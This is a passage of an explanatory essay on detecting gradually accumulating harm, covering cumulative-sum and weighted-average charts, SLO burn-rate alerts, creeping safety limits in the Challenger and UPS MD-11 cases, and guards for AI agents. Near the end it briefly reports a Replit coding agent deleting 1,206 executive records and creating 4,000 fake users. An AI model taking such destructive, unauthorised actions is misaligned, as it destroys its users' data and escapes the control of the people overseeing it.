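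The allowance makes the sum tend to fall while the process is healthy, and the floor stops it from falling below zero. Without the floor, a hundred healthy readings with *k* = 0.5 would take the sum to about −50. A shift of one σ would then add only 0.5 per reading after the allowance, so the sum would take another hundred readings to get back to zero.

Unlike the running total in dose accounting, a cumulative sum falls when readings are low, and its floor removes much of the effect of past readings. It is evidence that something has changed, but it does not measure how much harm has occurred.

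*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a simulated series that shows the method at work. The reference is 50 and σ is 5. After the seventh reading the true mean rises to about 56.5, a shift of 1.3σ. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the first twelve readings give:

| Reading | Value | Distance from 50, in σ | Cumulative sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
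| 1 | 40.2 | −1.96 | 0 | 48.0 |
| 2 | 56.2 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 49.7 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 | 52.1 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 | 50.7 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 50.6 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 52.7 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 | 54.1 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 | 55.1 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 | 55.2 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 | 55.6 |

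At reading 4, for example, the sum goes from 0.49 to 0.49 + 2.14 − 0.5 = 2.13. The sum passes 5 at reading 12, the fifth after the change. The single-reading chart has limits at 35 and 65, and none of the fifteen readings reaches either. The highest reading in the table, 60.7, came before the change.

The last column belongs to another trend test, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). Each new average *z* is a mixture of the latest reading *x* and the previous average:

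*z*ₙ = *λxₙ* + (1 − *λ*)*z*ₙ₋₁

With *λ* = 0.2, the latest reading has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and so on. The average starts at the reference of 50, and in this example the alarm goes off when the average is about 4.9 above or below that. This happens at reading 10. Unlike the 14-day alarm in the previous section, the EWMA chart compares its average with a fixed value, so a slow rise cannot raise the reference.

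The EWMA signalled two readings before the other trend test in this series by chance. Over many series the two tests perform almost identically, as the textbook's run lengths show.

| Shift in the mean | Single-reading chart | Cumulative sum (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | Weighted average (*λ* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
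| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

To detect a shift of one σ, the trend tests need about 10 readings, compared with 44 for the single-reading chart, and they have fewer false alarms. These figures slightly understate the trend tests' advantage, because the single-reading chart would need about 52 readings if its limits were wide enough for a false-alarm interval of 465.

The single-reading chart detects shifts of three σ or more faster than a cumulative sum does, so engineers often run the two together. This produces more false alarms, as often as one every 200 readings or so. More elaborate averages don't seem to help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) compared the plain weighted average with versions that average the averages two or three times, and concluded that the repeated averaging was not worth the effort.

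Another improvement is to start the cumulative sum at *h*/2 after a repair, in case the repair did not work. If the mean is still one σ off, this cuts the average detection delay from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

### Why nothing faster exists, in theory

Suppose readings follow a bell curve and the mean either stays at the reference or rises by *δ* standard deviations. The logarithm of how much more probable a reading is after the change than before it works out as

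*δ* × (*y* − *δ*/2)

This is the evidence that one reading contributes. Page's chart adds up the same quantity, apart from the constant factor *δ*, when the allowance is half the shift, which is why *k* = 0.5 goes with a shift of one σ. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) shows that the floor at zero makes the sum equal to the evidence from whichever starting date gives the strongest case for a change.

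Gary Lorden, an American statistician, asked how short the delay can be if false alarms must be at least *γ* readings apart on average. Lorden took the worst case over every possible time of change and every possible run of readings before it. In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971), the answer for large *γ* is approximately

delay ≈ log *γ* / *I*

where log is the natural logarithm and *I* is the average evidence per reading after the change. Page's chart achieves this as *γ* grows without limit. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the restriction to large *γ* and proved that the chart is exactly optimal by the same criterion for any false-alarm interval, provided that its height is set to give that interval.

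For a normal distribution, *I* is *δ*²/2. With *γ* = 465 and a shift of one σ, the formula gives 6.14/0.5, or about 12 readings, slightly more than the chart's actual 10.4. The formula is too high because it omits terms that are negligible only when false alarms are very rare.

The formula is more useful for showing how delay depends on the false-alarm rate and the size of the shift than for predicting exact delays. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five readings to the delay in detecting a one-σ shift. A shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

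These proofs assume that the readings are independent, that the change is sudden, and that the engineer knows exactly how readings behave before and after it. Real machines rarely meet all these assumptions. The proofs also apply only to the exact evidence formula, so *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026), which replaces that formula with an approximation, claims no optimality for its own rules.

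### Changes that stay hidden

When a shift is smaller than the allowance, the cumulative sum still falls on average, so an alarm depends on a chance run of high readings. With an allowance of *k* = 0.5, a shift of a quarter of σ takes about 140 readings to detect. A shift of a tenth of σ takes about 350, which is hard to distinguish from the false-alarm interval of 465 readings. If the readings have no scatter, a shift below the allowance never produces an alarm. An engineer can lower the allowance, but must then raise the alarm height to limit false alarms, which makes the chart slower to react to large shifts.

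A gradual rise takes longer to detect than the run lengths in the table suggest, because those assume a sudden jump. If the mean rises by *s* standard deviations per reading and we ignore the scatter, the sum stays at zero until the rise exceeds the allowance *k*, which takes *k*/*s* readings. The sum then grows faster and faster and reaches the height *h* after roughly another √(2*h*/*s*) readings. Detection therefore takes about 82 readings (50 + 32) at 0.01σ per reading and 600 (500 + 100) at 0.001σ.

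If the harm at each reading is proportional to how far the mean has moved, the slower ramp does more than five times as much harm as the faster one before its alarm. Scatter would make both alarms sound earlier, especially the one for the slower ramp, but many of those early alarms would look like false ones. An engineer who expects a ramp should calculate run lengths for a ramp. The software in Knoth (2024), *Statistical Process Control*, calculates these for the common charts.

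Correlated readings cause false alarms on a chart designed for independent readings, because their ordinary slow wandering looks like a change. The temperature of a large tank hardly changes in a minute, so sixty readings taken a minute apart contain much less information than sixty independent ones would. If the correlation between consecutive readings is 0.7, and it is multiplied by 0.7 with each further step, nearly six readings give as much information about the mean as one independent reading.

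Widening the limits removes the extra false alarms but delays detection. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) kept the interval between false alarms at 200 samples on a chart that tracks the ratio of two measurements. In one case, a 1% change took 4.0 samples to detect with weakly correlated readings and 7.2 with strongly correlated ones.

The reference and σ can also be uncertain, because they are estimated from a limited set of early readings. If the estimate of σ is 10% too low, the real allowance and height are 10% lower than intended, and the false-alarm interval drops from 465 readings to about 195. With 16 early readings, the estimate of the mean is typically off by a quarter of σ. If it is too high by that much, a real rise of one σ looks like 0.75σ and takes 17 readings to detect instead of 10.

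The textbook describes a correction that widens the limits to give a 90% chance of achieving the intended interval between false alarms. For a weighted average based on 100 early readings, this widened the limits by about 15%. The correction protects against chance error in the early sample, but if the machine was already faulty during those readings, the fault becomes part of the reference.

### Harm before the alarm

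A trend test allows harm to continue until its alarm goes off. If a change causes harm at a rate of *r* per reading, the harm by then is roughly

harm ≈ *r* × detection delay

plus whatever happens while somebody responds. Take the earlier budget of 100 units and a fault that does 5 units of harm per reading and shifts the readings by one σ. The cumulative sum lets through about 52 units on average, and the single-reading chart about 220. Those are only averages. One in ten of the single-reading chart's delays lasts longer than 100 readings, or 500 units of harm, and a cumulative sum also sometimes takes twice its average. No setting of the height guarantees a maximum, whereas a guard with a running total could refuse the event that would go over budget.

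The bound also shows why small changes deserve attention. If the harm per reading is proportional to the shift, say *r* = *cδ*, putting Lorden's delay into the formula gives

harm ≈ *cδ* × 2 log *γ* / *δ*² = 2*c* log *γ* / *δ*

Halving the shift halves the rate of harm but quadruples the delay, so the total harm before the alarm doubles. With the chart's actual run lengths, the total also rises with each halving, but by less than double. With *c* = 1, the total is about 8 units for a two-σ shift, 10 for a one-σ shift, 19 for a half-σ shift and 35 for a quarter-σ shift.

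How much a detection delay matters depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. If a filling machine starts underfilling bottles, the factory can hold back the last few hours' production and refill it, so a delay of ten readings creates some extra work. Hearing loss from noise, however, is permanent. For irreversible harm, the delay has to be shorter than the budget divided by *r*, and because the delay varies, the average needs to be much shorter than that. The *Titan* made only four deep dives after its strain data changed, so any test that typically needed ten readings would have detected the change too late.

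Most work on change detection fixes the false-alarm rate and then minimizes the delay. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, also considered the reverse, fixing the delay and minimizing false alarms. That seems more natural when the tolerable amount of harm is known.

The delay is measured in readings, so its length in calendar time depends on how often someone takes them. A delay of ten readings lasts less than half a day if they are hourly and a decade if they are annual calibrations. More frequent readings shorten the delay unless they are so correlated that they add little new information, but they also make false alarms more frequent in calendar time. A plant with a thousand sensors, each read hourly and averaging 465 readings between false alarms, gets about two false alarms an hour, enough that staff will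 probably stop investigating them.

### Burn-rate alerts

Engineers who run large websites have combined dose accounting with a test of the recent trend. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its site reliability workbook, starts from a service-level objective (SLO), a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which is 10,000 failures for a service that receives 10 million requests in that time.

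The burn rate is the current failure rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget in exactly 30 days. With a 99.9% target, a failure rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1, and a total outage is a burn rate of 1,000, which uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

A simple alert might go off whenever failures over the last ten minutes exceed 0.1%. Ten minutes at that rate uses only about 0.02% of the monthly budget, so a team could get 144 alerts a day and still meet its target. Raising the threshold to a burn rate of 36 over one hour reduces the noise but, like any threshold, misses failures that stay just below it. A service that burns at 35 times the sustainable rate would use up its whole budget in 20.5 hours without setting off the alert.

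Google therefore recommends using several windows at once. With steady traffic, the share of a 30-day budget used in a window is the burn rate times the window's length in hours, divided by 720, the number of hours in 30 days.

| Window | Burn rate | Failure rate for a 99.9% target | Share of 30-day budget | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 14.4 × 1/720 = 2% | Page an engineer |
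| 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 6 × 6/720 = 5% | Page an engineer |
| 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 1 × 72/720 = 10% | Open a ticket |

In a total outage, the average failure rate over the past hour reaches the alert threshold of 1.44% after 52 seconds. At a burn rate of 20, it takes 43 minutes. In both cases the service has used 2% of its budget when the alert goes off, if there were no failures in the hour before. Halving the rate of harm only doubles the delay, so smaller faults do not cause more harm before the alert, as they do with a cumulative-sum chart. This works because the system counts failures directly and, with enough traffic, the failure rate has very little scatter to average out.

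The three-day rule catches any leak that would exceed the 30-day budget, however slow. Thirty days contain ten three-day windows, so a service that uses no more than 10% of its budget in each window cannot use more than 100% in total.

Google's full version adds a short window, which for the two paging rules is a twelfth as long as the main one, and alerts only when the failure rate is over the limit in both. An alert then stops about five minutes after a short outage ends instead of continuing for an hour. Google advises against another common way to cut noise, waiting until the failure rate has stayed high for some minutes before alerting. With a ten-minute wait, a service could fail completely for five minutes out of every ten without an alert. Each five-minute failure uses almost 12% of the budget, so the ninth exhausts it.

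The recommended numbers suit busy services with targets near 99.9%. With a 90% target, even a total outage produces a burn rate of only 10, so the 14.4 rule can never go off. With a 99.999% target, a total outage uses the whole budget in 26 seconds, before anyone could respond. A service that gets ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% target has a budget of seven failures in 30 days. A single failure produces a burn rate of 100 for that hour and pages someone immediately. Google suggests adding artificial traffic or pooling several small services, but successful artificial requests can then mask a failure that affects only real users.

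### Choosing between an account and a trend test

Burn-rate alerts depend on a budget of failed requests, which can be counted individually. Counting events against a budget works better than a trend test when each event uses a known amount of the budget and the harm is permanent. It also catches steady harm, which a trend test cannot. A workshop that has been at 88 dBA since it opened gives its workers twice the noise dose NIOSH recommends as a limit in every eight-hour shift, but a chart with 88 dBA as its reference would not signal as long as the level stayed the same.

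Often nobody can estimate how much harm each event adds. A factory may not know how much each hour of running wears out a pump, but it can measure vibration and repair the pump when the vibration rises. A trend test is enough in this case if the pump was sound when the factory set the reference level and the fault develops over many readings.

A running total of harm and a trend test are both worth having when harm is permanent and the total depends on uncertain inputs. Testing a sensor's calibration records for a trend can catch drift before it corrupts the total. Testing the condition of the part or person for a trend can show that the harm assumed for each exposure was too low. The American hearing conservation programme similarly measures each worker's noise dose and compares yearly hearing tests with the worker's first. That comparison can reveal that a worker's hearing is more easily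 damaged by noise than the dose limit allows for, but only after some hearing has gone, and a trend takes years to emerge from yearly tests. Protection therefore has to come mainly from the dose limit.

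## Creeping limits: safety settings changed by small, approved steps

Many organisations approve small changes to budgets, alarm thresholds and inspection intervals with a routine signature, and send large ones to a full review. If reviewers measure each change from the previous setting, this rule does not limit how far a series of small changes can move the setting.

Take a machine with a load limit of 100, where any increase of up to 5% needs only a signature. Ten increases of 4% give

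100 × 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 148

The limit has risen by 48%, though no single change broke the 5% rule. After eighteen increases it has doubled. The rule is a reactive guard because it checks only the size of the current change. It has the same fault as the alarm that compared each reading with the average of the previous 14 days, since its reference point moves with the setting.

Harm can grow much faster than the setting does. In a metal part with a fatigue exponent of 5, a 4% increase in load makes each cycle do 22% more damage, and ten such increases make it do about seven times as much. If the load starts at 100 and the machine breaks outright at 150, the first increase brings the load to 104 and the tenth brings it to 148, but both are requests for a 4% increase. The tenth may even look better supported, because its author can point to nine earlier increases that caused no trouble.

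### Why the steps go the same way

People tend to relax safety limits more often than they tighten them, so the small changes add up. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, staff cannot cope with the workload; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers cut costs to move the work away from bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to move it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures tend to push the work towards the accident boundary.

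Managers see the bills every month and workers know when they are tired, but people usually find the accident boundary only by crossing it. Extra safeguards make the boundary harder to find. If a plant has three safeguards and the staff let one lapse, nothing happens, so they don't learn that they are closer to an accident. How close depends on the other two, which may be managed by people they never meet.

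One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Decisions about the harbour, the ship's design, its loading and its timetable had each made sense to the people who took them, but nobody could see how they combined.

Rasmussen's model does not locate the boundary or predict how fast work will approach it, so almost any accident fits the model afterwards. The model is a good reason to look for creeping limits, but an accident's fit with it is weak evidence that a particular organisation had them.

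### The O-rings before Challenger

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a well-documented case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's booster rockets came in sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup. The designers expected that hot gas would never damage either ring. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded 1.3 mm of a primary ring 7.1 mm thick. Engineers then tested rings with 2.4 mm cut away and found they still sealed, so NASA and the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, accepted erosion within that margin.

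In January 1985, soot got past a primary O-ring on a cold day. That April, a primary O-ring in one of the nozzle joints eroded by 4.3 mm and failed to seal, but the backup held. NASA managers put a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for each flight that followed. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* took off in much colder weather than any shuttle before it. A booster joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

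Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Engineers first saw the damage as a departure from the design. Each time it occurred, they analysed it, found a reason to accept it and saw the next shuttle return safely, until some damage seemed normal. Vaughan found that people at NASA had mostly followed the agency's rules, contrary to the popular story of managers who knowingly gambled, so following the rules more strictly would probably not have prevented the accident.

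The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected officials' claim that the joint had a safety factor of three. They based that claim on an O-ring that had eroded only a third as deep as it would need to before failing. But the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion, including the first 1.3 mm, was a failure by the original standard and meant that the engineers did not understand the joint.

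The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before *Challenger*'s last launch. Even if every flight had a 12% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

### UPS Flight 2976

On 4 November 2025, a UPS MD-11 freighter lost its left engine as it lifted its nose to take off from Louisville, Kentucky. It climbed about 30 feet and crashed into buildings beyond the runway. The crash killed the three pilots and eleven people on the ground, and a twelfth died of injuries 51 days later. The official final report is expected in late 2026 or early 2027, according to ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (July 2026). The evidence so far comes from investigators' interim documents, a two-day hearing in May 2026 and the companies' own submissions.

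The engine hangs from a pylon, a strut under the wing. At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a spherical bearing, which is a ball inside a steel ring called a race. A bolt through the bearing fastens the pylon to the wing. In the accident aircraft, fatigue cracks had started all the way round a groove on the inside of the race. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, the cracks covered about 75% of the fracture surface, and the remaining metal broke from overload. A broken race can load the lugs unevenly. Both lugs also had fatigue cracks, and both broke at take-off.

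Investigators found ten earlier failures of this kind of bearing on other MD-11s. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) has the fullest account of how the reports were handled. Boeing, which had bought the MD-11's designer in 1997, received the first report in 2002. The bearing's race had broken in half and one lug had bent. Boeing told the operator to replace the bearing at once and the surrounding structure at the next major overhaul. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the case through a safety review.

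In September 2007 a repair shop found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 cycles (one cycle is a take-off and landing). This time Boeing's safety review board considered the case and decided it was not a safety issue. Its engineers had calculated that a crack in the lug would hardly grow and that the joint would hold even if one of the two lugs failed. They also counted on mechanics to look at the mount every 30 months, because two kinds of visual inspection alternated, each on a 60-month schedule.

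That last assumption did not hold at UPS. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the airline's interval for both visual inspections was 72 months. Mechanics had last done both on the accident aircraft on a single day in October 2021, four years before the crash. Rasmussen had warned of this arrangement, in which one organisation relies on a safeguard that another controls.

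### Two letters about the bearing

Boeing redesigned the bearing to remove the groove. In May 2008 it recommended the new part to operators in a service letter, a notice manufacturers normally use for information and not for urgent hazards. In the letter, Boeing described a single failure, left out the cracked lug and told operators that their current inspections were sufficient.

Within nine months Boeing had three more reports, including one of another deformed lug. It sent one of the three for safety review, but as an extension of the 2007 case rather than a new event. In February 2011 Boeing updated its letter to list four failures on three aircraft. It again didn't mention damage to the lugs, and it repeated that a broken race did not endanger the flight. Operators could still replace a worn-out bearing with another of the old design.

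The lead investigator testified that UPS reviewed both letters and decided it needed to do nothing more, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026). UPS and Boeing now disagree about who should have acted. According to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026), UPS argues that Boeing had called the problem harmless and never added the new bearing check to the document airlines use to build their required maintenance schedules. Boeing replies that it had recommended better inspections and that operators are responsible for maintaining their own fleets.

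### From 19,900 cycles to 29,260

The lugs also required closer inspections, with equipment that can find cracks the eye would miss, and the first was originally due by 19,900 cycles. In 2014 Boeing applied to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, to extend the limits for 104 structural parts of the MD-11, including the lugs. Newsday (2026), which dates the request to 2015, reports that the aim was to let airlines combine more of their major maintenance and keep aircraft flying. This is the cost pressure in Rasmussen's model. The FAA approved the request after about a month, or about one working day for every five parts.

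The new limit for the lugs was 29,260 cycles. The preliminary report's figure of 29,200 is probably rounded, since AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* also gives the hearing's figure as "about 29,200". The difference has no bearing on the accident, because the aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles, more than 8,000 short of either figure, and nobody had yet done the inspection.

In AVweb's *Guest Post*, Teresa Konopka, a safety engineer formerly at Boeing, lists the cycle counts for five of the early failures. All five failures happened before the application.

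| Aircraft | Cycles | Share of original limit (19,900) | Share of new limit (29,260) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 failure | 8,515 | 43% | 29% |
| August 2007 failure | 8,663 | 44% | 30% |
| September 2007 failure, with cracked lug | 6,058 | 30% | 21% |
| October 2008 failure | 11,172 | 56% | 38% |
| February 2009 failure | 13,650 | 69% | 47% |
| Flight 2976 | 21,043 | 106% | 72% |

### The limit, the reports and the analysis

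Under the original limit, the close inspection would have come due 1,143 cycles before the crash. Mechanics would probably have noticed a broken race or a cracked lug if there was one by then, but nobody knows when the damage began. So the longer limit removed a real chance to prevent the crash.

But the old limit did not protect against the five earlier failures in the table, because all of them came well before 19,900 cycles. The aircraft with the cracked lug could have flown nearly 14,000 more cycles before its first close inspection. MD-11s may now fly again only with new bearings, which operators must replace every 4,000 cycles, a fifth of the original inspection limit.

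The limit also rose by 47% in a single step, almost exactly as much as in the ten small steps of the first example combined. Under a rule against changes above 5%, the increase would have gone to a full review. The gradual change in this case was the growing acceptance of broken bearings, which is closer to Vaughan's account of the O-rings.

Another problem was that the reports were scattered. Of the ten failures, operators reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, with only two reported to both and one to neither. By early 2009 Boeing had received at least five reports, three of which included a bent or cracked lug. That is hard to reconcile with the belief that a broken race leaves the joint sound, but the pattern is visible only when someone compares the reports. Searching the FAA's records for a pattern was also difficult because people had entered the same part under different names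 and codes, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*. Under today's procedures, each similar failure would get its own case, and several cases could prompt the FAA to investigate.

The most serious mistake was probably Boeing's analysis of what a broken bearing could do. If the second lug could have held the engine, ten broken bearings would have been an expensive nuisance, and a complete list of them would not have changed that. With a correct analysis, one cracked lug in 2007 would have been reason enough to act. The mistake also weakened the other protections by giving UPS a reason not to change its inspections and Boeing a reason to treat the later reports as more of the same.

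### Going back to the original reference

Reviewers can stop small changes from adding up by comparing each proposal with the original setting and capping the total change. With a cap of 10%, the machine's load limit can go from 100 to 104 and then to 108.2. A third increase, to 112.5, needs a full review, however small it is by itself. At that review, somebody has to present evidence about the hazard, such as a new strength test.

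If the evidence is good, the reviewers may reasonably adopt a new reference, but they should keep the old one on file. Otherwise, the limit can start creeping again in steps of 10%. OSHA suggests comparing checksums of a robot's safety settings, but this catches slow creep only if the stored checksum comes from the original settings, not the last approved version. An operator who raises an AI agent's budget after each alert likewise needs a record of the original budget.

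Even if each safety setting has its own cap, the combined risk can still rise too far. If a risk is proportional to each of five settings, relaxing every setting by 10% raises the risk by 61%. Before the MD-11 crash, UPS was doing visual inspections less often than Boeing had assumed, and the close inspection had been moved back by 9,360 cycles. Anyone reviewing one of these intervals also needed to look at the other.

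A cap does not correct a decision that was wrong from the start, so new incidents must be able to reopen old approvals. One way is to record with each approval what it assumes and what observation would overturn it. In its 2007 decision, Boeing assumed that a broken race would not lead to failure of the lug joint. If that assumption had been recorded as a condition, the next report of a deformed lug would have reopened the case, and anyone applying to extend the inspection limit would have had to address it. An approval can also have an expiry date, which forces a review even if nobody reports anything.

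This works only if the reasons for each decision are kept on record. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 failure, and its witnesses could not explain why the company had sent some of the later reports to safety review and not others. One easy precaution is to note the database, the part and the dates behind every figure, as Konopka began doing after an FAA official asked where a failure rate in a briefing had come from.

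### Hindsight and justified changes

Drift is much easier to see after an accident. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people thought the outcome of a historical episode had been more predictable if they knew what it was. The warnings about the MD-11 bearing also look clearer in a table of six rows than they did at the time. Boeing now sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, of which half describe potential safety issues and only 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action. At that rate, the handful of bearing reports between 2002 and 2014 would have sat among nearly 50,000 others. Accident investigations also cover only the relaxed limits that ended badly.

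Many relaxed limits are improvements. Some sensors at Sizewell B hold their accuracy for years, so calibrating them less often avoids needless risk. Inspecting an engine mount also carries risks, because the bearing is hard to see without removing the engine. In 1979 a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, lost an engine and crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people. Maintenance crews had damaged the pylon while removing and refitting the engine.

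Limits sometimes move towards safety. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; McDonnell Douglas Model MD–11 and –11F Airplanes* (2007) tightened several MD-11 inspection limits after a revised crack analysis. One first inspection moved from 19,000 cycles to 10,200, and another from 19,900 to 15,750. A rule against changing the original settings would have blocked these corrections too.

Reviewers can still tell a justified change from drift before they know the outcome by asking what anyone has learned about the hazard since the last decision. At Sizewell B, the answer was years of sensor readings. Boeing based its case for the longer limit on a fatigue calculation and certification data from around 1990, and apparently did not account for the failures in service. The FAA may not have known about the cracked lug, but it knew about a service letter and two of the failures, which was enough reason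 to ask Boeing how long the bearings were lasting in practice.

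## What builds up when AI agents take many small actions

Broken bearings on MD-11s turned up one at a time over many years, but an AI agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, often with nobody checking each one. Agents are now usually built on a large language model. An agent acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. For example, it might open a file, run a test, read the error message and change a line. Its trajectory is the sequence of all its actions and observations in one run.

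Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a series of individually approved operations can add up to an outcome nobody authorised. In one example, an investor was building a prototype with Replit's coding agent, which worked well enough for eight days. On the ninth, it deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake users.

The argument is sound, but the example doesn't fit it very well. Deleting the records was a large, sudden harm, and a reactive guard that blocked deletions from that database would have prevented it without any memory of the first eight days. Whether an agent needs a running total depends on how the harm arises.

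### Three patterns that can share an average

Suppose an agent edits a document worth 100 points, and after 20 steps the document has lost about 20 points on average. That could happen in at least three ways.

| Pattern | Rule in this example | Average after 10 steps | Average after 20 steps | What a single run looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating harm | Every step destroys 1 point | 90 | 80 | A steady decline to 80 |
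| Sudden failure | Every step has a 1.1% chance of destroying everything | 89.5 | 80.2 | Usually intact, otherwise a drop to 0 |
| Changing behaviour | Step *n* destroys *n*/10 points | 94.5 | 79 | A decline that gets steeper |

The average scores for accumulating harm and sudden failure are almost identical, but researchers can tell the two apart by looking at individual runs. With accumulating harm, every document is slightly damaged, whereas with sudden failure four out of five are perfect and the fifth is lost. To detect changing behaviour, researchers need to compare early steps with late ones, preferably on the same task, because later tasks may be harder.

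Each pattern needs a different safeguard. A running total limits harm that accumulates, but it can't prevent a sudden failure because it stays at zero until the step that does all the damage, so that step needs its own check. Shorter runs also help, since cutting the run from 20 steps to 10 lowers the chance of a failure from about 20% to 10%. If behaviour changes during a run, a trend test might detect the change and a fresh start might reverse it, just as restarting the Patriot's computer corrected its clock.

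### Twenty edits to one document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much of a document survives a long series of edits by a language model. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses edits that can be undone, which avoids the usual need for a correct version of the document after every edit.

In one task, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference in content is damage. The model does ten of these round trips (20 interactions), starting each one from the ledger the last one produced.

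The benchmark covers 52 fields, from crystallography to music notation, with 310 sets of real documents. Most documents run to a few thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model also gets related files it doesn't need. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that extracts the document's content and scores how much of it survived, from 0 to 100. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not.

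All 19 models lost content, and on average about half of it was gone by the end. The three best did as follows.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Prediction if every round trip matched the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |

The last column assumes that each round trip loses the same proportion of the remaining content as the first. Gemini kept 96.8% of the content on its first round trip, so it would keep about 72% after ten (0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72). It finished at 80.9%, and the other two models exceeded their predicted figures by more.

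The most likely explanation is that some documents are much easier to edit than others. Suppose three-quarters of the documents never lose anything and the rest lose 12.8% of their remaining content on every round trip. The average score would be 96.8 after one round trip, 87.6 after five and 81.4 after ten, which is close to Gemini's results. The real documents don't fall into two such distinct groups, but they do vary a lot. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing, while Gemini kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. The loss would also slow because the edits repeat after a while and because content that is already gone can't be lost again.

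The loss slows down but doesn't stop. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7. Short tests also poorly predict performance on longer ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two interactions (91.5 and 91.1), but after 20 they scored 48.3 and 64.1.

### Mostly large drops

In individual runs, the harm looks much more like sudden failure than the gradual accumulation seen in these averages. A model typically gets through several round trips with almost no damage and then loses 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Drops of at least ten points account for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, 86% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and up to 97% for the weakest models. Better models have these drops later and less often, but they are not noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

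The published figures also allow a rough test of whether the chance of a large drop is constant. The next table shows the average chance that a run with no large drop so far will have one on its next round trip.

| Round trips | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| 2–3 | 5.4% | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| 4–5 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| 6–7 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
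| 8–10 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 4.7% |

The chance of failure falls over time, as would be expected if fragile documents fail early and sturdier ones remain. There is no sign here that the models get worse as the work goes on, but the benchmark is a weak test of whether they do, because every edit started in a new session with no memory of the earlier ones.

A check after every edit could prevent most of the loss if most of it comes in large drops. If the check caught every drop of ten points or more and the model then redid the edit without damage, GPT-5.4's loss over 20 interactions would shrink from 28.5 points to about 5, and Gemini's from 19.1 to under 3. The remaining loss would build up from smaller drops and would matter only in a very long job.

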